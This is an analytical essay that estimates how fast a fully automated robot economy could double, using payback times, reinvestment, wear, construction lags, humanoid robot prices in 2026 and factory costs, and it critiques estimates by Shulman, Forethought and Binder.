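# Payback times and biological replication as benchmarks for how fast robots could double

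## What a robot doubling time is and how it relates to payback

A robot doubling time is the time a population of robots that builds more robots takes to double. It applies to an economy that doesn't exist yet, in which machines can do all the work of making machines. Today human labour limits growth. World output takes a couple of decades to double, as the independent researcher Carl Shulman noted in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), and building factories much faster than that would mostly produce factories with nobody to work in them. If the factories could also make the workers, the pace of growth would depend on how quickly the factories and robots together could build another set like themselves.

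People have had to estimate that pace indirectly, from how soon a robot would earn back its price, how soon an energy system returns the energy used to build it, or how fast bacteria, insects and rats multiply. Shulman used both prices and biology on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 and estimated a doubling time of months. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar got figures between a few months and two years for present technology, settled on about one year, and thought days or weeks might eventually be possible. Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) used US government tables of what each industry buys from every other and found roughly a year. The scenario *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), also assumes about a year.

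The estimates range from days to about two years, a factor of more than a hundred. Some of that gap is because authors have different dates in mind, and today's machinery is very different from the best machinery physics allows. Much of the rest is because they count different things as what has to double.

### Doubling time, growth rate and payback time

The growth rate, g, is the continuous rate of increase per year. A stock growing at rate g becomes exp(gt) times as large after t years, where exp(x) is e (about 2.72) raised to the power x. The stock has doubled when exp(gt) equals 2, so the doubling time is 0.69/g years, because the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69. A growth rate of 0.69 per year means doubling once a year, and a rate of 8 per year, or 800%, means doubling about once a month.

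The payback time, P, is the time a machine takes to earn or produce as much as it cost to make. A machine that costs $100,000 and earns $50,000 a year, net of materials and electricity costs, has a payback time of two years.

"Earn or produce" covers two kinds of return, financial and physical. When Shulman worked through a payback calculation on the podcast, his host, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that it described a financial return. Shulman agreed, said that the two would diverge, and used the financial figure as a starting point. While robots are scarce, a robot that does a human's job earns close to a human's wage. But the growth of the robot population depends on how much a robot's work contributes to making more robots. Money is a fair measure of that only while a dollar of robot output buys the same amount of new robot, and a robot boom would change both the wage robots earn and the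 price of a new robot. Strictly, P in the formulas below is the physical payback time.

### What has to double

Forethought defines the robot doubling time as the time it takes to double the number of robots in the world, including other kinds of "physical actuators", meaning any machine that moves or shapes things under AI control. This measures the stock of robots, while news reports more often give yearly production, which can grow at quite a different rate. If a factory makes 1,000 robots a year and never expands, there are 1,000 robots after one year, 2,000 after two and 4,000 after four, so the stock has doubled twice with no growth in production. For a long-lived product with a large installed base, production can grow much faster than the stock. If 4 million machines are already at work, raising output from 100,000 to 200,000 a year doubles production but adds only 5 percent to the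 stock. Stock and production double in the same time only once growth has settled to a steady exponential rate.

A fast doubling is also weak evidence about self-copying if the resources come from outside. Forethought points to solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as goods whose numbers have doubled about every two years. Those doublings drew on a world economy vastly larger than the industries concerned. They are good evidence that factories can expand that fast with heavy investment, but they don't show that the products could have paid for their own increase.

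Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to reproduce only as a group, with a whole array of machines in many factories making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. They think it unlikely that a single robot will assemble a copy of itself, as the phrase "self-replicating robot" suggests. Shulman also asked about a group, namely how long a set of "computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment" takes to produce another equal set.

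P depends heavily on whether the cost covers a single robot or the whole network. The cost of a single robot is its price, while the cost of the network also includes the assembly plant, the steelworks, the power stations and the trucks. In the same essay, Binder describes a robot that pays for itself in six weeks and an economy that doubles in about a year. These figures are consistent because the robot is cheap relative to the value of its work and is also a small part of everything that would have to double along with it.

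### The full-automation assumption

All the formulas in this section assume full automation, meaning that AI and machines can do every task needed to produce more machines, including mining, haulage, repairs and management as well as assembly. Without full automation, twice as many lathes with the same number of machinists produce much less than twice the output, and growth slows as machines accumulate. Binder uses this to explain why economies now consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment, since there would be no one to staff extra factories.

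The assumption doesn't require robots that can look after children or argue in court, because those services aren't needed to build a steel mill. It also doesn't require new inventions beyond those needed for the automation itself. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of the theory, concludes that automating production alone, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise the growth rate. It also concludes that automating research would speed up this change, but might not cause it unless production were automated too.

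Binder argues that if automation were nearly complete, the few tasks left to humans would matter less than one might think. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move over to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. The arithmetic is right, but twentyfold growth is only a little over four doublings. Society would have about four years to retrain its workers and automate the last task if each doubling took a year, but only about four months if each took a month. It is hard to believe that most of the workforce could change jobs in four months, so Binder's argument is strongest for the slower growth rates he finds.

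The formulas can't show whether full automation will arrive. Binder's longer series on the same subject, *The AI industrial explosion* (2026), argues that a forecast of slow growth is implicitly a forecast that full automation won't happen, which may be correct but is a claim about technology rather than economics.

### From payback time to growth rate

Take a fleet of N robots. Each costs some amount to make and produces that same amount every P years. If all of the output goes into new robots, and new robots start work at once, the fleet adds N/P robots per year. Its growth rate, the addition divided by the size of the fleet, is

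g = 1/P

and the doubling time is 0.69 × P. With a payback time of one year, the fleet doubles in a little over eight months.

The fleet doubles before any robot has earned back its own price because the robots' earnings are pooled and reinvested. A single robot would need the full payback time, P, to earn the price of a second. A fleet of a thousand earns that price in a thousandth of the time, and the added robot starts earning immediately. After time P, compounding has made the fleet 2.7 times as large.

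Quick estimates often leave out the factor of 0.69. Forethought calculates that a humanoid robot could pay for itself in about five months and calls this a five-month doubling time, but continuous reinvestment would give about three and a half months. The omission makes the estimate a bit too slow, which hardly matters next to the other uncertainties. (The summary table in Forethought's note also inverts its two fractions, putting yearly output over cost, but the worked numbers use the correct fractions.)

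Economists will recognise this as the AK model of growth, in which output equals capital, K, multiplied by a constant, A, so extra capital never becomes less productive. That is a strong assumption in standard economics, and economists usually defend it by counting people's skills as a kind of capital. Full automation gives it a more literal basis, because the workers themselves would be capital. A is then equal to 1/P.

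### Reinvestment and wear

Real machines break, and real owners spend some of the proceeds. Write s for the share of output that goes back into making machines, and d for wear, the fraction of the stock that wears out each year. Then

g = s/P − d

which is the textbook AK result, given in *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (2016) as the savings rate times A, minus depreciation.

Halving the reinvested share doubles the doubling time if wear is negligible, and more than doubles it otherwise. How much wear matters depends almost entirely on the payback time. *The AI industrial explosion* cites US statistics showing yearly losses of 10 to 20 percent for equipment and 2 to 4 percent for buildings. For a robot with a six-week payback and full reinvestment, the reinvested share divided by the payback time (s/P) is 8.7 per year, so subtracting 0.15 for wear makes almost no difference.

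A system with a payback time of two years grows at 0.5 per year without wear and doubles in about 17 months. Wear of 0.15 lowers the growth rate to 0.35 and raises the doubling time to two years. If the owners also consume half the output, the rate falls to 0.10 and doubling takes seven years. With a little more consumption or wear, the stock would stop growing. Wear and consumption therefore affect doubling time much more when payback is slow than when it is fast, and estimates for whole economies have to treat them much more carefully than estimates for single robots. By comparison, Binder puts the doubling time of an automated economy that reinvests half its output at 20 months.

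The published rates of wear may not fit robots well. They include obsolescence, where an owner scraps a working machine because a better one is available, and that would disappear if technology stood still. On the other hand, machines with moving parts wear roughly in proportion to use, and everyone in this literature assumes that robots work day and night.

### Construction lag

So far we have assumed that each new robot starts work as soon as the fleet has paid for it. In practice there is a construction lag, L, between committing materials to a new machine or factory and getting its first output.

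The robots that enter service today are the ones the fleet paid for L years ago, when it was smaller. Yearly additions are therefore N/P with the old value of N. In a fleet growing steadily at rate g, the old value is smaller than today's by a factor of exp(gL), so the growth rate is exp(−gL)/P. Rearranged:

g × exp(gL) = 1/P

The unknown g appears twice, because the faster the fleet grows, the more it loses by waiting. No ordinary algebra isolates it, but a few rounds of trial and error on a calculator will find it. (Mathematicians write the solution as g = W(L/P)/L, where W is the Lambert function, defined as the solution of exactly this kind of equation.)

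Economists have studied this equation before. Michał Kalecki introduced a fixed delay between investment and production in 1935, and Bambi (2008), in *Endogenous growth and time-to-build*, analysed it inside the AK model. The survey *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling* (2025) describes the model, in which capital grows by an amount proportional to the capital one delay period earlier, minus consumption. If consumption is zero and wear is ignored, steady growth in that model follows the formula above.

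Binder's six-week payback assumes a $30,000 robot that does $30-an-hour work around the clock.

- With no lag, the growth rate is 52/6, or about 8.7 per year, and the fleet doubles in about 4 weeks.
- With a lag of six months, the equation becomes g × exp(0.5g) = 8.7. The solution is g = 2.5 per year, and the fleet doubles in about 3.3 months.

The robot's cost and productivity are unchanged, but the doubling time is three and a half times as long. The lag can be treated as interest. At an interest rate of 5 percent, waiting two years for a factory adds about 10 percent to its cost. In a fleet growing at a rate of 2.5 per year, resources tied up for six months could have grown by a factor of 3.5 elsewhere, so the $30,000 robot in effect costs over $100,000.

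The doubling time in the example can be shorter than the lag because each batch of robots is ordered before the previous one is finished. At any moment, about two and a half robots are on order for each one at work.

The table gives the doubling time in months for three payback times, with everything reinvested and no wear.

| Construction lag | Payback 3 weeks | Payback 6 weeks | Payback 1 year |
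|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 8.3 |
| 1 month | 1.0 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| 6 months | 2.5 | 3.3 | 11.8 |
| 12 months | 3.9 | 5.0 | 14.7 |

In the right-hand column, the lag is mostly short compared with the payback time, so the payback time mainly determines the doubling time. With a one-year payback time, a six-month lag lengthens the doubling time from 8.3 months to 11.8, which is a real increase but doesn't change the rough answer. With the same lag, a machine that paid for itself in six months would double in about 7.3 months, or 1.6 times as fast.

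When payback takes a few weeks and the lag lasts many months, the lag is the main limit on how fast the fleet doubles. Productivity then helps only logarithmically, with each tenfold improvement adding a roughly similar amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it by ten. With a six-week payback and a six-month lag, making the robot ten times as productive shortens the doubling time from 3.3 months to 1.5. Making it a hundred times as productive, so that it earns back its price in ten hours, shortens the doubling time to about four weeks, roughly what the original robot would achieve with no lag. Halving the original robot's lag would cut its doubling time to 2.3 months, while doubling its output would cut it to 2.5.

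One formula holds all of this together:

(g + d) × exp(gL) = s/P

With a six-week payback, a six-month lag, half the output reinvested and wear of 0.2 per year, the calculated doubling time is about five months. This is about five times the original four-week estimate for the same robot.

L might be weeks for robots coming off an existing production line, but it is longer for the factories that make them. *The AI industrial explosion* notes that most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. It also points out that builders commit materials gradually, so the average dollar is tied up for only about half the construction time. A six-month build therefore has an effective lag of about three months, and the six-month lag in the example corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build.

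The halving is an approximation, and it slightly understates the doubling time when growth is very fast. If the builders spread the cost evenly over a construction time T, the fleet grows by a factor of exactly 1 + T/P every T. For the robot with a six-week payback and a six-month build, the doubling time is 2.5 months, compared with 2.3 from the approximation.

All these rates apply once growth is steady. Bambi proved that the model with a delay has a single steady growth path, and that an economy approaches it in waves, because a burst of orders becomes a burst of new capacity one lag later. If a fleet's earnings began funding new robots today, with a six-month lag and no earlier orders pending, none would arrive for six months, whatever the payback time.

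## How soon a robot earns back its price

A robot's wage payback is its price divided by what a human would earn for the work the robot does in a year. It is useful for estimating how fast robots multiply only if the robot can do the worker's job, works more hours than the worker does, and produces output worth the wage. The robot must also cost little to buy and run, and its earnings must buy more robots at the same price.

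### The estimates

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman told Patel to consider a factory worker who earns $50,000 a year. A robot that matched the best workers and worked around the clock might produce "a few hundred thousand dollars" of value a year. If the robot cost $50,000, it would pay for itself in "some months", or two to three months if it produced $200,000 to $300,000 a year. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman was a little more cautious. He assumed that industrial robots cost $50,000 to $100,000 and each replace several workers, and he estimated a payback time of well under a year. That estimate also relied on the improvements he expected if the industry grew by several orders of magnitude.

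In the Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar imagine that humanoid robots able to do every human physical task appear tomorrow. They cost what humanoids cost today. American manual workers earn about $40,000 a year. The robots work day and night, which triples their output, and AI directs them so well that they match the most productive workers, which doubles it again. Each robot therefore produces 6 × $40,000 = $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, the payback time is 100,000/240,000 of a year, or five months. Davidson and Hadshar call this estimate too simple and lengthen it, mainly to account for the cost of new factories.

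The six-week payback of Binder's $30,000 robot comes from valuing all 8,760 hours in the year at $30, for a total of about $263,000.

In all three estimates, the robot produces $200,000 to $300,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume it works three shifts and is twice as good as an average worker, while Binder assumes it is only as good as the worker but never stops. Almost all of the difference between the payback times of five months and six weeks comes from the price of the robot.

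The same calculation gives even shorter payback times for computer hardware. Shulman took an Nvidia H100, an AI chip that cost about $30,000 and that he thought roughly comparable to a human brain in raw computation. If it did work worth $100 an hour, it would earn back its price in 300 hours, or 12.5 days. Binder calculated that hardware replacing office workers would pay for itself in about a week. He starts from a server with eight AI chips, which costs about $425,000 including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. He assumes that matching a brain takes a thousand trillion operations a second, an estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith. One server could then do the work of about 30 people working around the clock, or 130 people working normal hours.

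A one-week payback implies that those people earn about $84 an hour. At $30 an hour, payback would take nearly three weeks. The brain estimate is a larger source of uncertainty, because Carlsmith's plausible range runs from a hundredth of the central figure to a hundred times it. At the top of that range, Binder's one-week payback becomes about two years.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, objected that an industrial economy might need years rather than months to double, because larger and more complicated things in nature take longer to do so. Shulman agreed that the trend is real but attributed much of it to the effort of finding food and, in humans, the years spent learning. A new robot doesn't have to learn this way, because its owner can copy the software from a trained one. He added that a sceptic would have to argue that robot manufacturing is already close to its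 limits, and that even then the doubling time might only rise to two or four years.

### Prices and performance in 2026

Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, cut the starting price of its R1, one of the cheapest humanoids, from 39,900 yuan to 29,900 (about $4,400), according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). A low price leads to a short payback only if the robot can do paid work, and robots in this price range are mostly for consumers and developers. The $13,500 Unitree G1 that Binder mentions is the size of a child.

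Industrial models cost more, though not always much more. The People.cn report *Humanoide Roboter erobern den Massenmarkt* (2026) gives a starting price of 89,900 yuan (about $13,000) for Astribot's T1 and an average of 308,100 yuan (about $45,000) for Leju's Kuavo series in 2025. The Shenzhen company EngineAI says a general-purpose humanoid that can do practical tasks costs less than 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), according to TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026). At the upper end, Humanoid.Guide's directory entry *Walker S2* lists UBTech's factory humanoid at $80,000, with the label "Not Verified".

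Davidson and Hadshar took their $100,000 figure from a range of $30,000 to $150,000. Goldman Sachs Research gave the same range in 2024, but eWeek's *How Much Does a Humanoid Robot Cost?* notes that the range covers manufacturing cost, not selling price, and shouldn't be used as a 2026 figure. $100,000 now looks high. Binder's $30,000 is well within the range of current prices, although robots at those prices can't do what his robot does.

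UBTech's chief brand officer, Michael Tam, said in January 2026 that the Walker S2 was 30 to 50 percent as productive as a human, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes and quality control (Ngo, *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans*, 2026). A company has little reason to understate its robot's productivity, so the true figure is unlikely to be much higher. BMW has been trying out humanoids from the American company Figure at its South Carolina plant, where they move parts from containers to trolleys. A BMW logistics executive said they were "still slower than humans" (Carscoops, *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, 2026).

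Robots do better on a single repetitive job. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes one that taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, where a worker took about 18. At that speed, it produces about 40 percent more per hour. The article also reports that Aitu, which makes robots that separate pieces of fabric and line them up for sewing, estimates that one would pay for itself in about 18 months at its current efficiency. That estimate, which comes from the seller, is thirteen times as long as Binder's six weeks. Aitu's general manager also says the robots can't yet run a whole production process without people.

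The table shows how much payback time depends on price, hours and speed, with human work valued at $30 an hour and running costs left out. One shift is 2,000 hours a year, and the 40 percent speed is the middle of UBTech's range. The prices are EngineAI's ceiling, Binder's assumption and the Walker S2's listed price.

| Robot price | Human speed, round the clock | Human speed, one shift | 40% speed, round the clock | 40% speed, one shift |
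|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 0.7 months | 3 months | 1.7 months | 7.5 months |
| $30,000 | 1.4 months | 6 months | 3.4 months | 15 months |
| $80,000 | 3.7 months | 16 months | 9 months | 40 months |

The longest payback time is almost 60 times the shortest. Of the three inputs, hours matter nearly as much as price, though people seldom argue about hours.

Payback time depends just as much on the wage. Shulman put mean income worldwide at about $10,000 a year, or $5 an hour for a normal working year. At that wage, Binder's robot takes eight months to earn back its price instead of six weeks. The machine and its work are the same in both cases, so the difference is not evidence of how fast robots can build robots.

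### Whether better AI would be enough

All of the estimates assume AI that can control a robot body as well as a person controls their own, so they don't imply that current robots can replace workers in general. The performance figures are therefore mainly relevant to when the calculation would start to apply, unless the robots' bodies also turn out to be a problem.

Binder argues that robot hardware won't keep AI from doing skilled physical work. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. People have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to perform surgery. If a competent person can do skilled work by controlling a machine, an equally competent AI should be able to do the same work with it. Shulman expected hands to be the scarcest part. He thought they were expensive partly because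 companies make few of them, which he attributed to the lack of software good enough to use them.

*China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026), a Reuters investigation, provides decent support for this. The industry executives and researchers it quotes think Chinese robots have excellent hardware but lack intelligence. "A lot of what we see is dancing disguised as working," said one chief executive. Software is improving, however. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's robots completed 56 percent of trials of chores such as making beds in 30 homes they had not seen before, compared with 9 percent for a version without Figure's data on human behaviour. A 56 percent success rate is useless for most employers, but a gain of that size from data alone suggests that more data could help a lot.

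The Reuters investigation also describes a training centre in Liuzhou where people use headsets and handheld controllers to steer humanoids through simple tasks. An experienced trainer gets one usable movement in about 50 attempts, and a novice might need 300. This doesn't fit Binder's argument so well, because these robots already have human intelligence in charge and are still slow and awkward. The trainers may be strict about what counts as usable, since they want clean examples for an AI to learn from, and an AI wired directly into the robot wouldn't have to work through a headset. Even so, the machines themselves are probably part of the problem. The Walker S2, for example, still needs a person to change its hands between tasks, according to TechSpot's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*.

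A robot that can do a person's job may not be worth that person's wage. A factory won't pay more for the robot than for the next cheapest way to do the work, which may be a conveyor belt. Ben Armstrong, an automation researcher at MIT, told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", as Carscoops noted. Competition from simpler machines lowers what a humanoid can earn, but it doesn't weaken the broader case much. If those machines can do the work for less, automated production is cheaper than the humanoid estimate implies. Binder uses humanoids for that reason, as a conservative stand-in for whatever equipment would actually do the job.

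### Idle time, repairs and computing

Little evidence supports the assumption that robots can work around the clock. *Humanoid Robot Price Break*, a 2025 article on low-cost models, reports about two hours of operation per battery charge. The batteries are swappable, and the Walker S2 can change its own, so charging needn't stop the work, but wear could. Xinhua says that continuous operation puts heavy demands on durability, heat management and the life of components. The most impressive endurance result in the article is an eight-hour trial in which a robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error.

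Running costs barely change the payback time of a robot that earns $263,000 a year. Binder puts its power use at about one kilowatt, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs less than $900 a year. If repairs, electricity and a share of a human technician's time came to $20,000 a year, Binder's payback time would rise from 6 weeks to 6.4. But an $80,000 robot that works one shift at 40 percent of human speed earns only $24,000 a year. With the same running costs, it would clear $4,000 a year and take 20 years to earn back its price. This probably explains much of why companies can be enthusiastic about future humanoids while struggling to make money from present ones.

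Computing is a bigger omission, because the $30,000 in Binder's estimate covers only the robot's body. If controlling the body takes as much computation as a human brain, by his own figures each robot needs a thirtieth of a $425,000 server, or about $14,000 of hardware. The robot and its share of the server would then pay for themselves in nine weeks. If the control software needs ten times as much computation, the payback time is about eight months. Binder replies that the cost of any given level of AI ability falls quickly, so even if the first human-level systems only just matched workers on cost, they would cost a fraction as much within a year. That seems reasonable given the recent record.

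### What happens to wages when robots are common

The more serious objection is that the estimates value a robot's work at a wage that the robots themselves would push down. An employer pays $30 for an hour of work because that is roughly what one more hour adds to output, given the current number of workers and machines. Robots add to the supply of labour, so if machines, buildings and land don't increase as fast, each extra robot adds less to output than the one before.

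A textbook model gives a rough size for this effect. Suppose labour receives two-thirds of income and capital one-third, and output follows the Cobb-Douglas formula, proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is labour. The wage is then proportional to (K/L)^(1/3). With ten times as much labour and the same capital, the wage falls by a bit more than half, and Binder's payback time rises from six weeks to 13. With a hundred times as much labour, it rises to 28 weeks.

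Robots would take a while to lower pay noticeably across the whole economy. The world has about 3.5 billion workers, and a robot that never stops works as many hours as 4.4 of them, so doubling the supply of labour would take some 800 million robots. Reaching that number from one million would take almost ten doublings. Pay would fall much sooner in the particular jobs robots can do, such as stacking boxes and inspecting parts if those are their only skills.

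Shulman doesn't dispute this. He told Patel that human hands and legs would lose their value as workers once the number of robots approached the number of people. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he described investors building more machine labour until the return was too low to attract them. But the payback time depends on the robot's price as well as the wage, and defenders of fast doubling base their answer on the price.

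People make robots, so if labour gets cheaper, robots do too. Suppose a robot takes H hours of labour to make, plus M dollars' worth of everything else. At a wage of w, it costs wH + M. If it works h hours a year, it earns wh, and the payback time in years is

P = (wH + M)/(wh) = H/h + M/(wh)

The wage cancels out of the first term, so the robot takes the same time to supply the labour needed to make it, however low the wage is. The second term grows as the wage falls, because the robot must work longer to pay for the non-labour inputs.

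Forethought's note estimates that human labour makes up very roughly half the cost of making physical capital. On that estimate, Binder's $30,000 robot requires 500 hours of labour at $30 an hour and another $15,000 for everything else. The robot earns back each half in three weeks. If the wage falls to $10, the labour half still takes three weeks, because its cost falls too, but the other half takes nine, for a total of 12 weeks. If the robot's price had stayed at $30,000, the total would have been 18 weeks. In this example, the cheaper robot offsets about half of the increase in payback time caused by lower wages. The payback time would stay at six weeks only if machines, buildings and materials became cheaper as fast as labour did.

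The prices of physical goods might fall in time if robots also do the mining and build the machines. Much of what a robot factory pays for steel covers labour at the steelworks, and those hours belong in H. At first, though, prices would probably rise, because there would be plenty of labour but not enough equipment for it to use. Binder expects investors in the early years to compete for machinery and construction workers, pushing prices up before they fall.

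Better manufacturing could lower both terms. *Humanoide Roboter erobern den Massenmarkt* reports that Unitree's average selling price for a humanoid fell from about 593,000 yuan in 2023 to 167,000 in the first nine months of 2025. Part of that drop probably reflects a shift towards smaller models, but the article also cites cheaper components and research and production-line costs spread over more units. Davidson and Hadshar guess from the record of other industries that the number of robots would have to double between one and five times for the growth rate to double. Shulman thought that larger scale and removing human mental work could cut the cost of a robot at least tenfold, to perhaps $5,000, although building factories in a hurry would cancel much of the saving.

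The defenders also reply that physical output is what matters, and that Shulman used money only as a starting point. Binder measures growth in physical output from the outset. He argues that once machines make everything, goods become exponentially cheaper and a total in dollars stops meaning much.

This is right, and it limits what we can conclude from the wage estimates. The only solid physical result in Binder's six-week figure is that a robot working nonstop could supply the labour for its own replacement in about three weeks. That is good evidence that labour wouldn't hold back the growth of a robot population. The other three weeks reflect the price of machinery, buildings and raw materials in an economy where robots are rare. To find out how quickly robots could produce those inputs, we have to count the inputs directly.

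### Whether the earnings can buy more robots

The last premise is that an owner with $30,000 in robot earnings can use it to buy another robot. That requires a factory with room for the order, and the owner can't get the robot quickly if no one makes its parts yet. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that Elon Musk told analysts in 2026 that Tesla's Optimus would be the hardest product to scale up that the company had ever made, because "there is no existing supply chain."

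If a robot could earn $263,000 a year and factories couldn't keep up with orders, it wouldn't sell for $30,000. A buyer willing to accept a two-year payback would offer more than $500,000. Buyers would bid the price up until a robot was no better an investment than anything else, and the manufacturer would collect the difference. The payback time would rise from six weeks to years, even though building a robot would take just as long as before. A six-week payback can't last in an ordinary market, because either more robots arrive and the value of their work falls, or too few arrive and their price rises.

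The defenders think that profit would get the factories built. A manufacturer that could sell a $30,000 machine for half a million dollars would have a strong incentive to expand and plenty of money to do it, and Shulman expected carmakers to convert their plants. The profit would be large while the shortage lasted, but it can't by itself shorten the time it takes to build a factory.

There is no sign of such a shortage yet. Chinese companies build 85 percent of the world's humanoids and have trouble finding buyers, according to Chan (2026) in *China builds 85% of the world’s humanoids robots for cheap at scale*. Tam of UBTech says that manufacturers are racing to order, but he attributes this to fear of falling behind competitors such as Tesla rather than to savings on wages. *UBTech*, a comment from MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, describes the company's partnerships with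 large technology firms so far as pilots and concept tests. If a robot on the market today could pay for itself in six weeks, factories would be competing to buy it and paying far more than it cost to make.

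## Counting the factories as well as the robots

A robot's price covers materials, parts, labour and a charge for the use of the factory. The charge is small because the manufacturer recovers the factory's cost over many years of sales. But doubling the world's robots within a year would require a second set of factories in that year, and wage payback leaves out most of what somebody would have to pay to build them.

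### The factory-cost multiplier

In Forethought's note, Davidson and Hadshar correct for this by multiplying the factory part of the robot's cost by the write-off period divided by the doubling time. The write-off period is the number of years over which the manufacturer spreads the factory's cost. If it is 10 years and the doubling time is one year, the factory part becomes 10 times as large.

Suppose a factory costs $100 million and makes 1,000 robots a year for 10 years. Spread over all 10,000 robots, the factory adds $10,000 to the cost of each one. But if a fleet has to build that factory to add 1,000 robots in a single year, it spends $100,000 on the factory for each robot added that year. The factory still has nine years left, so the money isn't wasted, but the fleet needs all of it at the start.

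Davidson and Hadshar's robot costs $100,000 and earns $240,000 a year. Suppose that $10,000 of the price is factory charge (they don't give a figure, so this one is my assumption).

 Ten years of charges at that rate come to $100,000, so with a payback time of P years the factories cost $100,000/P per robot. Everything else costs $90,000. The robot has paid for itself when

240,000 × P = 90,000 + 100,000/P

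P appears on both sides of the equation because a faster doubling makes the factories more expensive. The solution is 0.86 years, or about 10 months, which is twice the original five months. At that pace the multiplier is nearly 12, and the factories cost $116,000 per robot, more than everything else combined.

Strictly, the multiplier should use the payback time, as the equation does, rather than the doubling time. With continuous reinvestment, the fleet then doubles in about seven months, compared with three and a half months without counting the factories.

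The answer depends heavily on the assumed charge. The table keeps the robot's price at $100,000 and its earnings at $240,000 a year.

| Factory charge in the price | Payback time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 5 months | 3.5 months |
| $5,000 | 8 months | 6 months |
| $10,000 | 10 months | 7 months |
| $30,000 | 15 months | 11 months |
| $50,000 | 19 months | 13 months |
| $100,000 | 24 months | 17 months |

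A tenth of the price might be reasonable for the plant that assembles the robot, but the factories that make the motors and the steel in them also have to double. If labour is about half the cost, as Davidson and Hadshar estimate for physical capital, and most of the rest pays for buildings and machines across the supply chain, the right row is closer to $50,000 than to $10,000.

Interest has the opposite effect. If the factory's owner wants a 10 percent return, charges of $10,000 a year for 10 years cover a factory that cost only about $61,000, rather than $100,000. The payback time in the example then falls from 10 months to just under nine.

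Including the factories also means that higher earnings shorten a robot's payback time by less. If the robot in the example earned twice as much, its payback time would fall from 10.3 months to 6.7 rather than halve. Payback times based on the highest wage estimates therefore change the most. If a tenth of the price of Binder's $30,000 robot is a charge for the factory, its payback time rises from six weeks to nearly five months.

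### The cost of building in a hurry

Davidson and Hadshar also expect factories to cost more when people build them quickly. They reason that doubling the robots in five months would mean building factories in weeks instead of the usual one to two years, a 50-fold speed-up, which would be hugely expensive if possible at all.

This seems too pessimistic, because a growing fleet can start its factories before it needs them. A one-year build has an effective lag of about six months. Adding that lag to the $10,000 example raises the doubling time from 7 months to about 8.5, and a two-year build raises it to about 10. The calculation assumes that construction is no faster than it is now, and that the fleet has many factories under construction at any moment.

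It would still have to build a great many factories at once, which could push up prices. This happened recently on a small scale in the United States. Real investment in factory buildings grew by 24 percent in 2022 and 52 percent in 2023, according to *Real Private Fixed Investment* from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts. The bureau's price index for the same buildings, *Private fixed investment in structures*, rose by 31 percent over those two years.

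The price rises don't match the growth in factory building very well, so they may overstate the penalty for growing fast. Prices rose 23 percent in 2022, when inflation was high everywhere, and only 7 percent in 2023, when factory building grew much faster. In 2024 investment grew by another 17 percent and prices hardly moved. So an industry can apparently double its output in two or three years without a ruinous rise in costs, but doubling it every few months would be far faster than anything in these figures.

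Davidson and Hadshar conclude that both problems stop mattering at a doubling time of around two years, because the multiplier is then only 5 and ordinary construction schedules are fast enough. They say a robot produces six times as much in two years as in five months, but the correct figure is 4.8. The error makes little difference. With a two-year doubling time, the robot would cost $500,000 and earn $480,000 even if its entire $100,000 price were factory charge, so two years is close to the worst case for this robot. They settle on a range of one to two years.

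They then shorten the doubling time to about a year or less, arguing that AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost. If human thinking makes up half the cost, free AI thinking would halve the doubling time. That share is hard to reconcile with their other estimate that all labour, including manual work, makes up about half the cost. If thinking makes up a quarter of the cost, a doubling time of one to two years would fall to 9 to 18 months.

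### How long factories take to produce their own value

Davidson and Hadshar put more weight on a second method, which compares the value of existing factories with the value of what they produce and leaves out the humanoid. If a factory worth $1 billion produces $1 billion of new machinery a year, then factories like it could copy themselves in a year. For American manufacturing in 2022, Forethought gives $5.4 billion of physical capital and $2.6 billion of value produced, which suggests that copying would take about two years.

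The figures for manufacturing's value added and capital should be in trillions of dollars, not billions. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* series puts manufacturing's value added, meaning its sales minus what it buys from other industries, at $2.67 trillion in 2022. The bureau's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* gives $33.7 trillion for all private capital other than housing. The construction industry alone had $458 billion in capital, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, a commercial copy of the same accounts, so manufacturing can't have had only $5.4 billion. The ratio between capital and value added is unaffected because both figures are off by the same factor.

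Davidson and Hadshar adjust the two years by judgement:

- Building factories faster might cost more, though they consider this a small effect because ambitious projects already finish in under a year.
- The ratio ignores the cost of human labour.
- Automated factories can run day and night, which they expect to more than make up for the labour.
- Very capable AI management might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four.

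The result is again roughly a year or less.

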